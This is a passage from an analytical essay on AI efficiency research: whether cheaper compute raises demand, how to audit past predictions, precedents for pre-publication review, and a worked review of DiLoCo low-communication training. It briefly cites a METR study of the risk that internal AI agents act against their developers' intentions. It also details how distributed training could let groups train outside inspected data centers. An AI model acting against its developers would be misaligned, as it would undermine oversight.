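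The price elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 percent. Suppose people ask a model a million questions a day, and a new technique halves both the compute and the price per answer.

| Price elasticity | Answers per day afterward | Total compute compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 million | 71 percent |
| 1 | 2 million | 100 percent |
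| 1.5 | 2.83 million | 141 percent |

If a technique cuts the compute per answer by a factor of k and the price elasticity of demand is ε, the number of answers rises by a factor of k^ε. Total compute then changes by a factor of k^(ε−1), so it rises only if ε is greater than 1. This assumes that providers pass the whole saving on to customers and that elasticity is the same at every price.

Measurements of elasticity only weakly support Nadella's prediction. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites an estimate of 1.2 for early cloud computing in 2013. At that elasticity, halving the compute needed per task would raise total compute by 15 percent. But the paper also cites more recent estimates of about 0.5 and of 0.63 to 0.94, which imply that total compute would fall. These studies all cover rented computers in general, and demand for AI may respond differently.

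AI use has risen as prices have fallen, but the lower prices may not be the cause. Fortune (2026) reports that the price of a token has fallen by more than 90 percent since 2023, while spending on language models has doubled since late 2025. Models also became much better over that time, so people would have wanted more tokens even at the old price. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found that coding agents used 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 and 118,000 in October. Its statistical tests could not isolate the effect of price, partly because people give more complex work to more capable models.

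A temporary sale comes closer to an experiment. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI cut the prices of two models, Terra and Luna, for less than three weeks. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use on its marketplace rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. But most of the market share the two models gained came from other companies' models. A technique that makes every company's model cheaper would not cause that switching, so the total increase in use would be much smaller.

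Nvidia's revenue therefore doesn't prove that the Jevons effect occurred. With an elasticity of 0.5, halving the price in the example reduces compute to 71 percent of its former level. If better models also double the number of questions people would ask at any given price, total compute rises to 141 percent of that level. The pessimists of January 2025 may have been right about how people respond to price and still wrong about demand for chips, because they left out the growth in demand that comes from better models.

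A new technique that makes AI cheaper could raise or lower demand for chips, so neither should be assumed. A prediction about demand should also include what is expected to happen without the technique.

### How to run a fair audit

Of the four predictions, only the one by Pilz and colleagues has clearly held up so far. Even in a random sample, one success in four would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 to 81 percent, and these four were not chosen at random. People remember the Google memo because it leaked and the DeepSeek panic because of the money involved, while a researcher who correctly predicted that a modest technique would help small laboratories probably got no attention.

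An auditor should choose the sample by a rule that doesn't depend on what happened later. For example, they could list every paper at a major 2023 conference that proposed an efficiency technique and included a claim about whom it would help, then draw a hundred at random. A sample of techniques that people still use would leave out most of the failures.

Someone who doesn't know the outcomes should then turn each prediction into a statement with a measure, a threshold and a date, because a vague prediction is easy to reinterpret to fit what happened. Sernau's "eventually" gives no date, so it would have to be recorded as unresolved. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) is more specific. It predicts that companies will increasingly use open models for repetitive automation and proposes to measure this by open models' share of the market for such tasks. An auditor would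 also need to know how large an increase counts, and by when.

Dborin's *Prediction* forecast in its title that a frontier open-source model would arrive on December 3, 2026. Dborin got the date by extending a trend line for the gap between open-source and frontier models until it reached zero. On December 3, by Raschka's measurement, the best open-weight model was still 93 days behind. Raschka used a different index from the same testing company, but a three-month gap is too large for the choice of index to matter much. Dborin had also averaged 18 benchmarks and found a steady gap of just under five months, which was a better guide than the trend line.

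The auditor also needs a base rate, which is how often each outcome occurs. Suppose 70 of the 100 techniques turned out to help frontier developers more. Someone who always answered "frontier" would have been right 70 percent of the time, so an expert who was right 72 percent of the time would have shown almost no skill. For the open-weight gap, the equivalent baseline is a prediction that the lag will stay the same. So far, that prediction has been more accurate than either the memo or the trend line.

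Finally, the audit should score scaling, adoption and demand separately, because a prediction can be right only because two mistakes cancel out. Scaling is the easiest to check if someone has measured the gain at several budgets. Scoring demand requires estimating how much use there would have been without the technique. Adoption will look skewed toward open developers, because closed ones rarely reveal their methods.

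## How research has been reviewed before publication

Governments have long reviewed research for its military uses, and AI companies now review papers for their value to competitors. No well-known review has compared how much a technique would help small developers with how much it would help frontier developers. Existing reviews are still a guide to what happens when someone must decide whether to publish, especially when the reviewer has a stake in the decision.

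### Precedents from before large language models

In 1940, American physicists agreed to hold back papers on nuclear fission that might help Germany build a bomb. Authors could still claim priority for their discoveries. For example, Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues submitted a report on plutonium in January 1941, and *Physical Review* printed it in 1946 with the original date of receipt. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then replaced voluntary secrecy with law. It restricted information about making nuclear weapons no matter who produced it, a principle known as "born secret". Congress loosened the law in 1954 to allow a civilian nuclear industry.

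In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats nuclear weapons information as "born secret," although the author, Howard Morland, had used only unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked the article in March, but the government dropped the case in September after others published similar information, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether "born secret" violates the First Amendment. By suing, the government also suggested that Morland was roughly right. A reviewer who publicly blocks a paper on efficiency could likewise signal to frontier developers that the method is worth looking for.

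Cryptographers accepted a milder system, which a panel recommended in 1981. They would voluntarily send papers to the US National Security Agency before publishing, and the agency could ask for changes, which authors could refuse. Intelligence agencies sometimes had the results already. Clifford Cocks, of the British agency GCHQ, devised what is now called RSA encryption in 1973, four years before three researchers at MIT invented it independently, and GCHQ kept his work secret until 1997. Outsiders in 1977 could not have discovered that GCHQ already had the method, and outsiders today likewise cannot learn which techniques frontier developers already use.

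In biology, the best-known dispute began in 2011, when two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board recommended publishing the papers without the details needed to repeat the work. It wanted to share those details with people who had a good reason to see them, but there was no system for doing so. The board reversed its advice in March 2012 after reading revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared within months with their methods included.

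OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-2 in 2019 is the closest of these cases to efficiency research. In February OpenAI published a paper describing the model but released only the smallest version, because it feared people would use the larger ones to produce misleading text. It released the others in stages, ending with the largest in November, after two graduate students had trained and released their own copy. OpenAI could stage the release because it had trained the model in several sizes. An efficiency technique can't be released in stages, since anyone who has read how it works can try it at any scale they have the computing power for.

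*Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and universities, draws on such cases to give general advice. It recommends that authors discuss the possible consequences of their work and report how much compute they used, that research leaders consider consequences earlier, and that conferences set up a separate process for judging risk. A compute figure helps in judging an efficiency technique only if the paper also reports how the gain changed across compute budgets.

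The recommendations call for more responsibility when a paper makes a larger contribution. This is a sensible way to ration reviewers' time, but a reviewer in 2024 might easily have underestimated Muon's contribution, seeing it only as a trick that had won a speed contest.

### Google DeepMind's embargo

Google DeepMind holds back some papers to protect its competitive position. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company waits six months before releasing "strategic" papers on generative AI, according to an excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Researchers often have to convince several colleagues that a paper should come out at all. The newspaper interviewed seven current and former DeepMind scientists for the report, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).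 One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

The Transformer's gain over older architectures grows with compute, so someone who wanted to avoid speeding up frontier developers might have withheld it in 2017. The effect would have depended on who withheld it. An academic who neither publishes nor uses a technique delays everyone. Google would have used the Transformer in its own models while its competitors went without. An embargo by a frontier developer therefore doesn't slow that developer, and it can concentrate power further.

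### Anthropic's redactions

METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed, contained evidence about how the company improves its models, although it was not a paper about a technique. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from it. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether the findings depended on it. METR lists in a table the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the redacted evidence is hard to describe without revealing it.

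In *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가*, a Korean account of the assessment, Park (2026) reports that the public version summarizes a full report of about 100 pages, which METR gave Anthropic on October 22. Mowshowitz points out that the redactions cover METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which could have informed the dispute over whether small experiments that use little compute are enough to keep research moving. Park adds that, partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it allocates compute. The check might have helped settle whether Anthropic's researchers sped up because of AI or, as Tadepalli argues, largely because they had more compute for experiments.

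Companies appear to be more open about how their models behave than about how they improve those models. In early 2026 METR studied the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. All four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, none of them redacted anything important to the conclusions.

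A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report on its research. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter of December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied that day in a letter of the same title that a good reason to withhold something from the public does not justify withholding it from a committee that will keep it confidential. He asked for a copy by December 11.

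### A treaty that restricts both directions

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues work, would take such decisions away from companies. Its Article VIII would restrict improvements to the methods used to create frontier models if they made those models more capable, or made AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It would also restrict decentralized training and training methods optimized for consumer hardware. Other clauses cover better AI chips and alternatives to machine learning.

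The two restrictions on training methods address different ways around a limit on compute. A more efficient method for frontier models would let a developer build something more dangerous without exceeding the limit. A good method for training on gaming cards would let people train outside the data centers that inspectors can watch, even if it were useless to frontier developers. A researcher therefore couldn't win approval just by proving that a technique favors small developers, because it might do so by making ordinary computers good enough for training, which would be grounds for restricting it.

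Some of the techniques discussed earlier would be easy to classify. QLoRA, which lets people fine-tune a quantized model on a gaming card, looks like a training method for consumer hardware. Speculative decoding would probably fall under the first restriction, because developers use it in reinforcement learning to create frontier models. A technique for running a small, already trained model on a phone is harder to classify, because it isn't a training method and may have no role in making frontier models.

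An international agency would decide such cases and could redraw the categories as technology changed. It would classify restricted research as controlled or banned. Governments would monitor controlled research, while a ban would cover doing, funding, teaching and publishing the research. The draft's closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, but nuclear secrecy covered a fairly narrow subject that required rare materials. Researchers throughout machine learning pursue efficiency in their ordinary work, so the agency would have far more papers to judge.

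| Review | Who decides | Main question | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | US government | Does it concern nuclear weapons? | publication or legal secrecy |
| Cryptography, from 1981 | author, after government advice | Would it harm national security? | publication, changes or withdrawal |
| H5N1 papers | authors and journals, after government advice | Could it help cause a pandemic? | publication with or without methods |
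| GPT-2 | OpenAI | Would people misuse the model? | staged release |
| Google DeepMind's papers | the company | Is it strategically valuable? | publication, delay or silence |
| METR's assessment | Anthropic | Could it speed up other developers? | publication or redaction |
| Article VIII (proposed) | international agency | Does it advance frontier AI or weaken enforcement? | no restriction, monitoring or a ban |

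### Choices between publishing and silence

A researcher who is unsure about a technique can delay the paper, leave something out or show it to only a few people. These choices can affect small and frontier developers differently.

The effect of a delay depends on how soon each side would have found the technique anyway. In the earlier example with high guesses, either developer would have needed 18 months to find it without publication. Publication gave it to the frontier developer 8.6 months sooner on average and to the compute-poor developer 6.5 months sooner. A six-month embargo cuts both benefits by a third, to 5.8 and 4.3 months, so the frontier developer still gains more. If the frontier developer would have found the technique within six months, the embargo removes its whole benefit, while the compute-poor developer keeps two thirds of its own. But in that case the frontier developer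 had little to gain from publication, only 0.9 months under the middle guesses.

Leaving out the code is more likely to hurt small developers than frontier companies. A frontier company has engineers who can write an efficient version from a description, whereas a university group may have nobody to spare. Withholding code is therefore a bad way to favor small developers, though it may still make sense for someone who fears proliferation.

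To favor small models, a researcher could release well-tuned code for them but leave out the large-scale results and the rules for adapting settings to larger models. Frontier developers would then have to repeat that work, as Moonshot did with Muon. They have the staff and chips to do it, so this might delay them by only a few months. Leaving out the results would also hide the evidence that other people need to check whether the technique favors small models.

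Researchers can also publish a result without the method. Kaplan did this with Anthropic's pretraining loss, which shows how much the models have improved but not what caused it. This helps outsiders follow progress. With a new technique, however, announcing that a large gain is possible may be enough to make others search for the method, as happened after OpenAI released o1.

Sharing a paper within a trusted group gets the author advice without making the method public. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute proposed a network of peers in 2020 as one aid to responsible publication. Efficiency techniques are harder to review this way because the people best able to test them at large scale mostly work for frontier developers. A government institute or a university with a big cluster could do some of the testing. Including most small developers in the group would spread the benefits further, but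 the method probably wouldn't stay secret among that many members.

### Commercial motives

A company that withholds a method for safety looks the same from the outside as one that withholds it for profit. White gives both reasons for the redactions in his letter, writing that the information is "highly commercially sensitive" and that it could accelerate other developers. Both can be true, and people who worry that AI is advancing too fast may be glad that Anthropic's rivals don't get its methods, even if Anthropic is protecting its revenue.

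A company's motives for withholding research are easier to tell apart when the research wouldn't help anyone train a model. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports claims by researchers that DeepMind held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models, as well as work on the weaknesses of OpenAI's. Fear of speeding up AI can't explain withholding the work on Google's models, and is unlikely to explain withholding the work on OpenAI's.

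Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is a less clear case. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic stated in the public version that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. The difference mattered because Anthropic had set a twofold acceleration as an early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company had plausibly crossed the threshold by July, but agrees that the models of that time posed a low risk of catastrophe. The private wording, which readers can now see, would hardly have helped a competitor. Anthropic may simply have been reluctant to publish an uncertain number, and it considered its central estimate more likely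 too high than too low, but the public version still left out the doubt that readers most needed to know about.

Having reviewers with no product to protect would remove much of this problem. Academic reviewers may compete with the author for jobs and credit, but they don't profit from using a technique while others wait for it to be published.

### Outside scrutiny

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The inventors of new optimizers had published their methods, so Wen and colleagues could show that many of the claims for them were exaggerated. Wen's team published too, so Qiu and colleagues could then dispute its finding about Muon. If a reviewer had relied on the inventors' own figures, several modest techniques would have looked dangerous enough to withhold, and nobody outside would have been able to correct the error.

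Supporters of review can reply that scrutiny doesn't have to be public. METR saw unreleased benchmark scores and training data that Anthropic would never have published, and it reached its own conclusions. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report, and he suggests that Congress subpoena the rest. This is a good reply when the outsiders are independent and have enough access, but everyone else still has to rely on METR's judgment, which METR said was happening "much more than would be ideal". For a single technique, confidential scrutiny would mean paying an independent team to repeat the main experiments before the decision, which could cost more than the original work.

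### Researchers' careers

Employers can't judge an unpublished paper. A six-month delay might hardly matter to a professor, but a doctoral student could miss out on a job if the paper isn't published in time for a hiring season. Strict rules may also hurt companies. Fortune (2026) reports data from Zeki, a firm that tracks scientific talent, showing that DeepMind now hires about two researchers and advanced engineers for every one who leaves, down from roughly 12. Zeki's researchers suggest that tighter publication rules may have made DeepMind less appealing. But a quarter of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic, which also guards its methods closely, so publication rules are unlikely to be the main reason for the decline.

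Reviewers can easily protect a junior author's claim to have been first. The wartime physicists did this by recording the date each paper was received. Today an author can keep a paper secret but publish its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text, and later use it to prove that the paper existed on that date. This establishes priority, but it gives a junior author nothing to show an employer while the paper is withheld. Partnership on AI recommends that research leaders commend people who identify harmful consequences of their work. A commendation would help more if it were a detailed reference from someone who had read the withheld paper.

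### How well reviewers can predict harm

Past predictions about efficiency give little reason to trust reviewers' foresight, and even good reviewers will delay many harmless papers when harmful ones are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 1,000 papers would do serious harm, and that reviewers delay 80 percent of those and 20 percent of the rest. They would delay 16 harmful papers and 196 harmless ones, so about 12 of every 13 delays would be mistakes.

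Partnership on AI doesn't expect authors to foresee every harm. It regards trying to do so as a way for researchers to get better at anticipating consequences. That is a reasonable argument for asking them to write a paragraph about consequences, but a poor one for blocking their papers. Partnership on AI also acknowledges that review can create a false sense of security.

If reviewers checked only papers with unusually large gains, a larger share of the papers they delayed would be harmful. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 papers report such gains, including 10 of the 20 harmful ones. Reviewers who judged each paper as accurately as before would delay 8 harmful papers and 8 harmless ones. They would miss 12 harmful papers instead of 4, but 188 fewer harmless papers would have to wait. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm one paper can do and on whether a delay would prevent the harm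 or only postpone it. Missing a harmful paper is also harder to correct than a mistaken six-month delay, because nobody can withdraw a method once others have read it.

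## A review procedure applied to one technique

A reviewer can apply the tests in seven steps, which are based on published criteria but are not an established checklist. The second step adapts Sanderson and colleagues' distinction between compute-dependent and compute-independent advances. They describe low and high compute as parts of a continuum, so it makes sense to ask for results at three or more compute budgets. The last column is for a reviewer who wants to help compute-poor developers without speeding up frontier developers.

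| Step | Evidence required | Result that would stop publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the side to favor and the measure | a written aim, measure and limit, fixed before anyone sees the results | no agreement on a limit |
| 2. Estimate the gain at three or more scales | tuned runs of both methods, with ranges for 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP | even the lowest frontier estimate is over the limit |
| 3. Find the resource it saves | savings in FLOP, memory, data, time and bandwidth, and who lacks each | only frontier developers lack it |
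| 4. Ask who can adopt it | the hardware, staff and software it needs, and any real users | only frontier developers can |
| 5. Add the indirect gain through experiments | how much cheaper pilot runs become | faster research alone is over the limit |
| 6. Estimate the counterfactual | signs that frontier developers already have it | the middle estimate is over the limit |
| 7. Choose a form of disclosure | what each side could do with the idea, the code and the large-scale results | every useful form is over the limit |

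If the reviewer stops at any of steps 2 to 5, the result is provisional, because step 6 may show that frontier developers already have the technique. If a step gives only a wide range, the reviewer uses both ends of it in the later steps.

Low-communication training lets machines in distant places train one model while exchanging data only occasionally. It is a good test case because people first expected it to help scattered small groups. Google DeepMind published the best-known version, DiLoCo, in 2023. Suppose Google had kept it secret, and a university group had now discovered it independently and wanted to publish. We can use the real experiments since 2023 as the group's evidence. For step 1, suppose the reviewer decides that publication may advance each frontier developer by at most one month of ordinary progress, on average.

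### Local steps, averaging and the outer update

In standard training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model, processes part of each batch and exchanges gradients with the other groups after every step. This requires very fast connections between the groups. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way would take 5,000 years over a typical home connection, which uploads about 60 million bits per second.

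Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each site work alone for much longer. One round has four steps:

1. Every site receives the same shared model, with parameters θ.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the text for H steps, using AdamW, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters, θᵢ, from the shared ones, and the k sites average the differences: Δ = (1/k) · Σ(θ − θᵢ).
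4. A second, "outer" optimizer treats Δ as if it were a gradient and updates the shared model.

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, and their average is 0.08. With an outer learning rate of 1 and no momentum, the new shared value is 0.92, the plain average of the two sites' values. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also uses momentum, so it moves the model further in directions that have been consistent across recent rounds. Douillard and colleagues found that this worked much better than plain averaging.

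In one test, DiLoCo trained a model with 150 million parameters across eight sites, with 500 local steps per round. It reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower is better). Standard training with the same compute and a batch eight times larger reached 15.30 but needed 500 times as much communication. Using the same compute for eight times as many ordinary steps gave the best perplexity, 14.72, but took eight times as long. In this test, DiLoCo therefore saved time and communication but not compute.

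### Step 2: the gain at different sizes

The first paper also tested models with 60 million and 400 million parameters, but it compared them with single-site training that used an eighth of the compute, so the results can't give a compute-equivalent gain. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) ran a better test in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They tuned DiLoCo and standard training separately at seven sizes from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with 30 local steps per round. They then trained models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, using settings predicted from the smaller models.

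In the paper's fit for standard training, loss falls in proportion to N^(−0.0953), where N is the number of parameters. Training text grows in proportion to N, so compute C grows as N² and loss falls as roughly C^(−0.048). A loss 1 percent too high is therefore equivalent to wasting about a fifth of the compute. Applying this conversion to the paper's measured losses gives the following gains over standard training.

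| Parameters | Compute | 2 sites | 4 sites | 8 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | 1.0 × 10^18 FLOP | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 550 million | 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 2.4 billion | 6.9 × 10^20 FLOP | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 10 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 1.04 | 0.94 | not tested |

Most of these gains are below 1, so splitting the work usually takes extra compute. This penalty is smaller in larger models, which favors the frontier. Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo scales better than standard training, which holds with two sites, but the evidence is weaker with four. Their fitted curves for four sites imply that DiLoCo should overtake standard training at about 4 billion parameters, but it was still 0.29 percent behind at 10 billion, about the same as at 2.4 billion. They did not tune the settings for the largest models, so poor settings may have caused this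 gap, as they probably did in the dispute over Muon.

DiLoCo also beat standard training when there was only one site, and so no communication to save, with a gain of about 1.04 at 10 billion parameters. In that case it is a slightly better optimizer, which anyone could use.

10^25 FLOP is a long way to extrapolate. A range of 0.9 to 1.1 for two to four sites seems reasonable. If progress is threefold per year, a 1.1-fold gain equals about one month of progress, so Step 2 doesn't stop publication.

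### Step 3: bandwidth and failures

DiLoCo reduces the bandwidth training needs, meaning the amount of data a connection must carry per second, so a reviewer who counted only FLOP would miss nearly all of its benefit. Charles and colleagues simulated a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 to find how fast the connection between sites must be to keep the chips busy half the time. Standard training needed 324 billion bits per second, while DiLoCo needed 4.3 billion with 100 local steps per round and 1.7 billion with 300. Even 1.7 billion is 28 times the upload speed of a typical home connection, so small groups also have to compress what they send.

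Small groups in different places have never had fast connections to one another. Frontier developers have them inside each data center, but a large run may need more electricity than one place can supply. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that clusters of this size are already outgrowing single data centers. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI describes how a 10-gigawatt run could be spread over a dozen sites, but expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) had identified both uses, by large companies linking their own clusters and by communities training over the internet.

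A later version of the technique reduces the training time lost to chip failures, a problem only very large developers have. If each chip fails about once a year, a cluster of 150,000 chips has a failure every three and a half minutes, and in standard training one failure can hold up every chip. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which sites don't wait for one another. A central program merges whatever updates have arrived, gives more weight to sites that have processed more text, and lets a failed site rejoin later. The table shows how much of the cluster's time went to useful training in the paper's simulations. The standard method in the table can continue with fewer chips after a failure.

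| Simulated chips | Standard training | Eight decoupled sites | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 88% | 98% | 1.1 |
| 600,000 | 69% | 94% | 1.4 |
| 2.4 million | 40% | 80% | 2.0 |

This gain grows with scale. A group with 160 chips would have a failure only about every two days and would hardly notice the difference. Google's announcement makes the gain look larger. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) compares 88 percent useful time with 27 percent, but the 27 percent is for standard training that can't continue with fewer chips. The better standard method reached 58 percent in the same simulation of 1.2 million chips.

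In real training runs, a model with 5 billion parameters scored nearly as well with eight decoupled sites as with standard training, averaging 69.8 and 70.1 respectively on text benchmarks. But a 1 percent difference in loss could easily fail to show up in benchmark scores, so these results don't rule out the increase in loss that Charles and colleagues measured with eight sites.

Both sides lack a resource that the technique saves, so step 3 doesn't stop publication either.

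### Step 4: who has used it

In April 2024, Prime Intellect (2024) recommended DiLoCo for computers with slow internet connections, partly because machines can join or leave during training. It later trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on up to 112 H100 chips in different places, using about 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the largest collaborative run of this kind. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens, using about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and participants compressed their updates more than 146-fold. To guard against bad contributions, a program measured how much each participant's update lowered the loss on a small sample of text. The model scored 67.1 on MMLU, compared with 65.6 for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta had trained on almost twice as much text in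 an ordinary cluster. Covenant-72B did worse on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, scoring 80.6 against LLaMA-2-70B's 84.3.

Participants needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-center chips, so "small" here means a company or a well-funded laboratory. If eight equal groups would otherwise train alone, joining gives each of them access to eight times the compute. Multiplying by the table's 0.80 for 2.4 billion parameters reduces the gain over training alone to a factor of 6.4. Epoch AI estimates a larger efficiency loss for eight sites, a factor of 1.5, which would reduce the gain to 5.3.

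A group that can get one good cluster is probably still better off using it. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes an open project that finished pretraining a model on 18 trillion tokens in November. The model has 23 billion active parameters, so pretraining took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B. Its mixture-of-experts design suits a single well-connected cluster.

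Google has used the technique between its own data centers. According to Douillard, his team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 billion bits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods. The team also combined older and newer chips in one run. Epoch AI doubts that frontier companies will train over the public internet, because they can afford more efficient data centers. That prediction is sensible, but these companies could still use the same algorithm over private connections. Both sides can adopt the technique, so publication passes step 4.

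### Steps 5 to 7: the verdict

The indirect gain is probably small. Most pilot runs fit in one data center, where bandwidth is plentiful. The technique could help a company use idle chips elsewhere. In one test, Douillard, Rush and colleagues doubled the number of chips for part of a run with 2 billion parameters. This cut training time by 25 percent with their method but did not cut it with standard training. But a company with idle chips in several places can also run a separate small experiment in each, without linking them.

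In the example, Google already has the technique, so publication matters only for its rivals. They could well have found something similar, because DiLoCo combines federated averaging, published in 2017, with two familiar optimizers. The gain is 1.1, from fewer interruptions in a cluster of 150,000 chips, and is worth one month of progress. If each rival has a 0.5 chance of lacking the technique and a 0.4 chance of adopting it in that case, the expected lead is 0.5 × 0.4 × 1, or 0.2 months, well under the limit of one month. The lead lasts until the rival would have found the technique anyway.

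The group can therefore publish, and at step 7 it should release the code as well, for the sake of small groups.

### When one input changes

The gain of 1.1 applies if a rival could use all its chips in one run without DiLoCo, either in one place or over fast private connections. If the rival instead had two equal sites, neither able to get more electricity, and the connection between them was too slow for standard training, DiLoCo would double the compute available for its largest run.

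| Gain for a rival | Months of progress | Expected lead | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 months | publish |
| 1.6 | 5.1 | 1.0 month | borderline |
| 2.0 | 7.6 | 1.5 months | do not publish |

The two probabilities matter much less than the gain. If the gain is 1.1, the expected lead is only about a month, even if the rival certainly lacks the technique and would certainly adopt it. The reviewer should spend any remaining time on the gain, especially on the speed of the connections between rivals' data centers. If they can carry several hundred billion bits per second, 1.1 is about right. Epoch AI reports that Microsoft, Google and others are building interconnected gigawatt-scale data centers, which favors 1.1 for the richest companies. For a rival without such connections, the gain could be closer to 2.

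Partial disclosure wouldn't help much if the gain is 2. The group could publish only the parts that matter when the technique runs over the internet, such as heavy compression and checks on strangers' contributions, but those parts make little sense without the four basic steps. Any frontier engineer could write a working version from a short description of those steps.

### When the aim is to limit spread

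Someone who fears proliferation has to replace the measure in step 1 and reconsider every stopping result. One frontier developer's lead over another no longer matters, and a technique that worked only between giant data centers would pass easily. The five- or sixfold gain for small groups, previously the main reason to publish, now counts against it.

At present, these groups probably couldn't train something more dangerous than they can already download, which is the comparison that matters. Covenant-72B took about a tenth of the compute that Scher and colleagues estimate for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from 2025, and stronger open-weight models have appeared since.

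That could change. Epoch AI estimates that training over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. A network as powerful as Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could complete a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. One with as much invested in it as Bitcoin's could reach 3 × 10^27 FLOP. But such networks may never attract that much hardware, and spreading training over many sites wastes compute. Extrapolating to 10,000 sites, Epoch AI estimates that training would need six times as much compute, although Charles and colleagues tested no more than eight sites. Epoch AI doesn't expect these networks to catch up with the frontier this decade.

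The decision then depends on whether companies keep releasing strong open-weight models. If they do, small groups will have little reason to train a weaker one, and publication adds little danger. If they stop, joint training could become one of the main ways for small groups to get a powerful model. A reviewer can't know which will happen and can't withdraw the paper later, so withholding it would be reasonable under this aim, even though it seems harmless today. A reviewer worried about concentrated power could use the same figures to argue for publishing, even if frontier developers gain a factor of 2, because small groups gain more. *Article VIII* of the draft treaty would make the estimates unnecessary, since it restricts distributed training methods regardless of how large the gain is.
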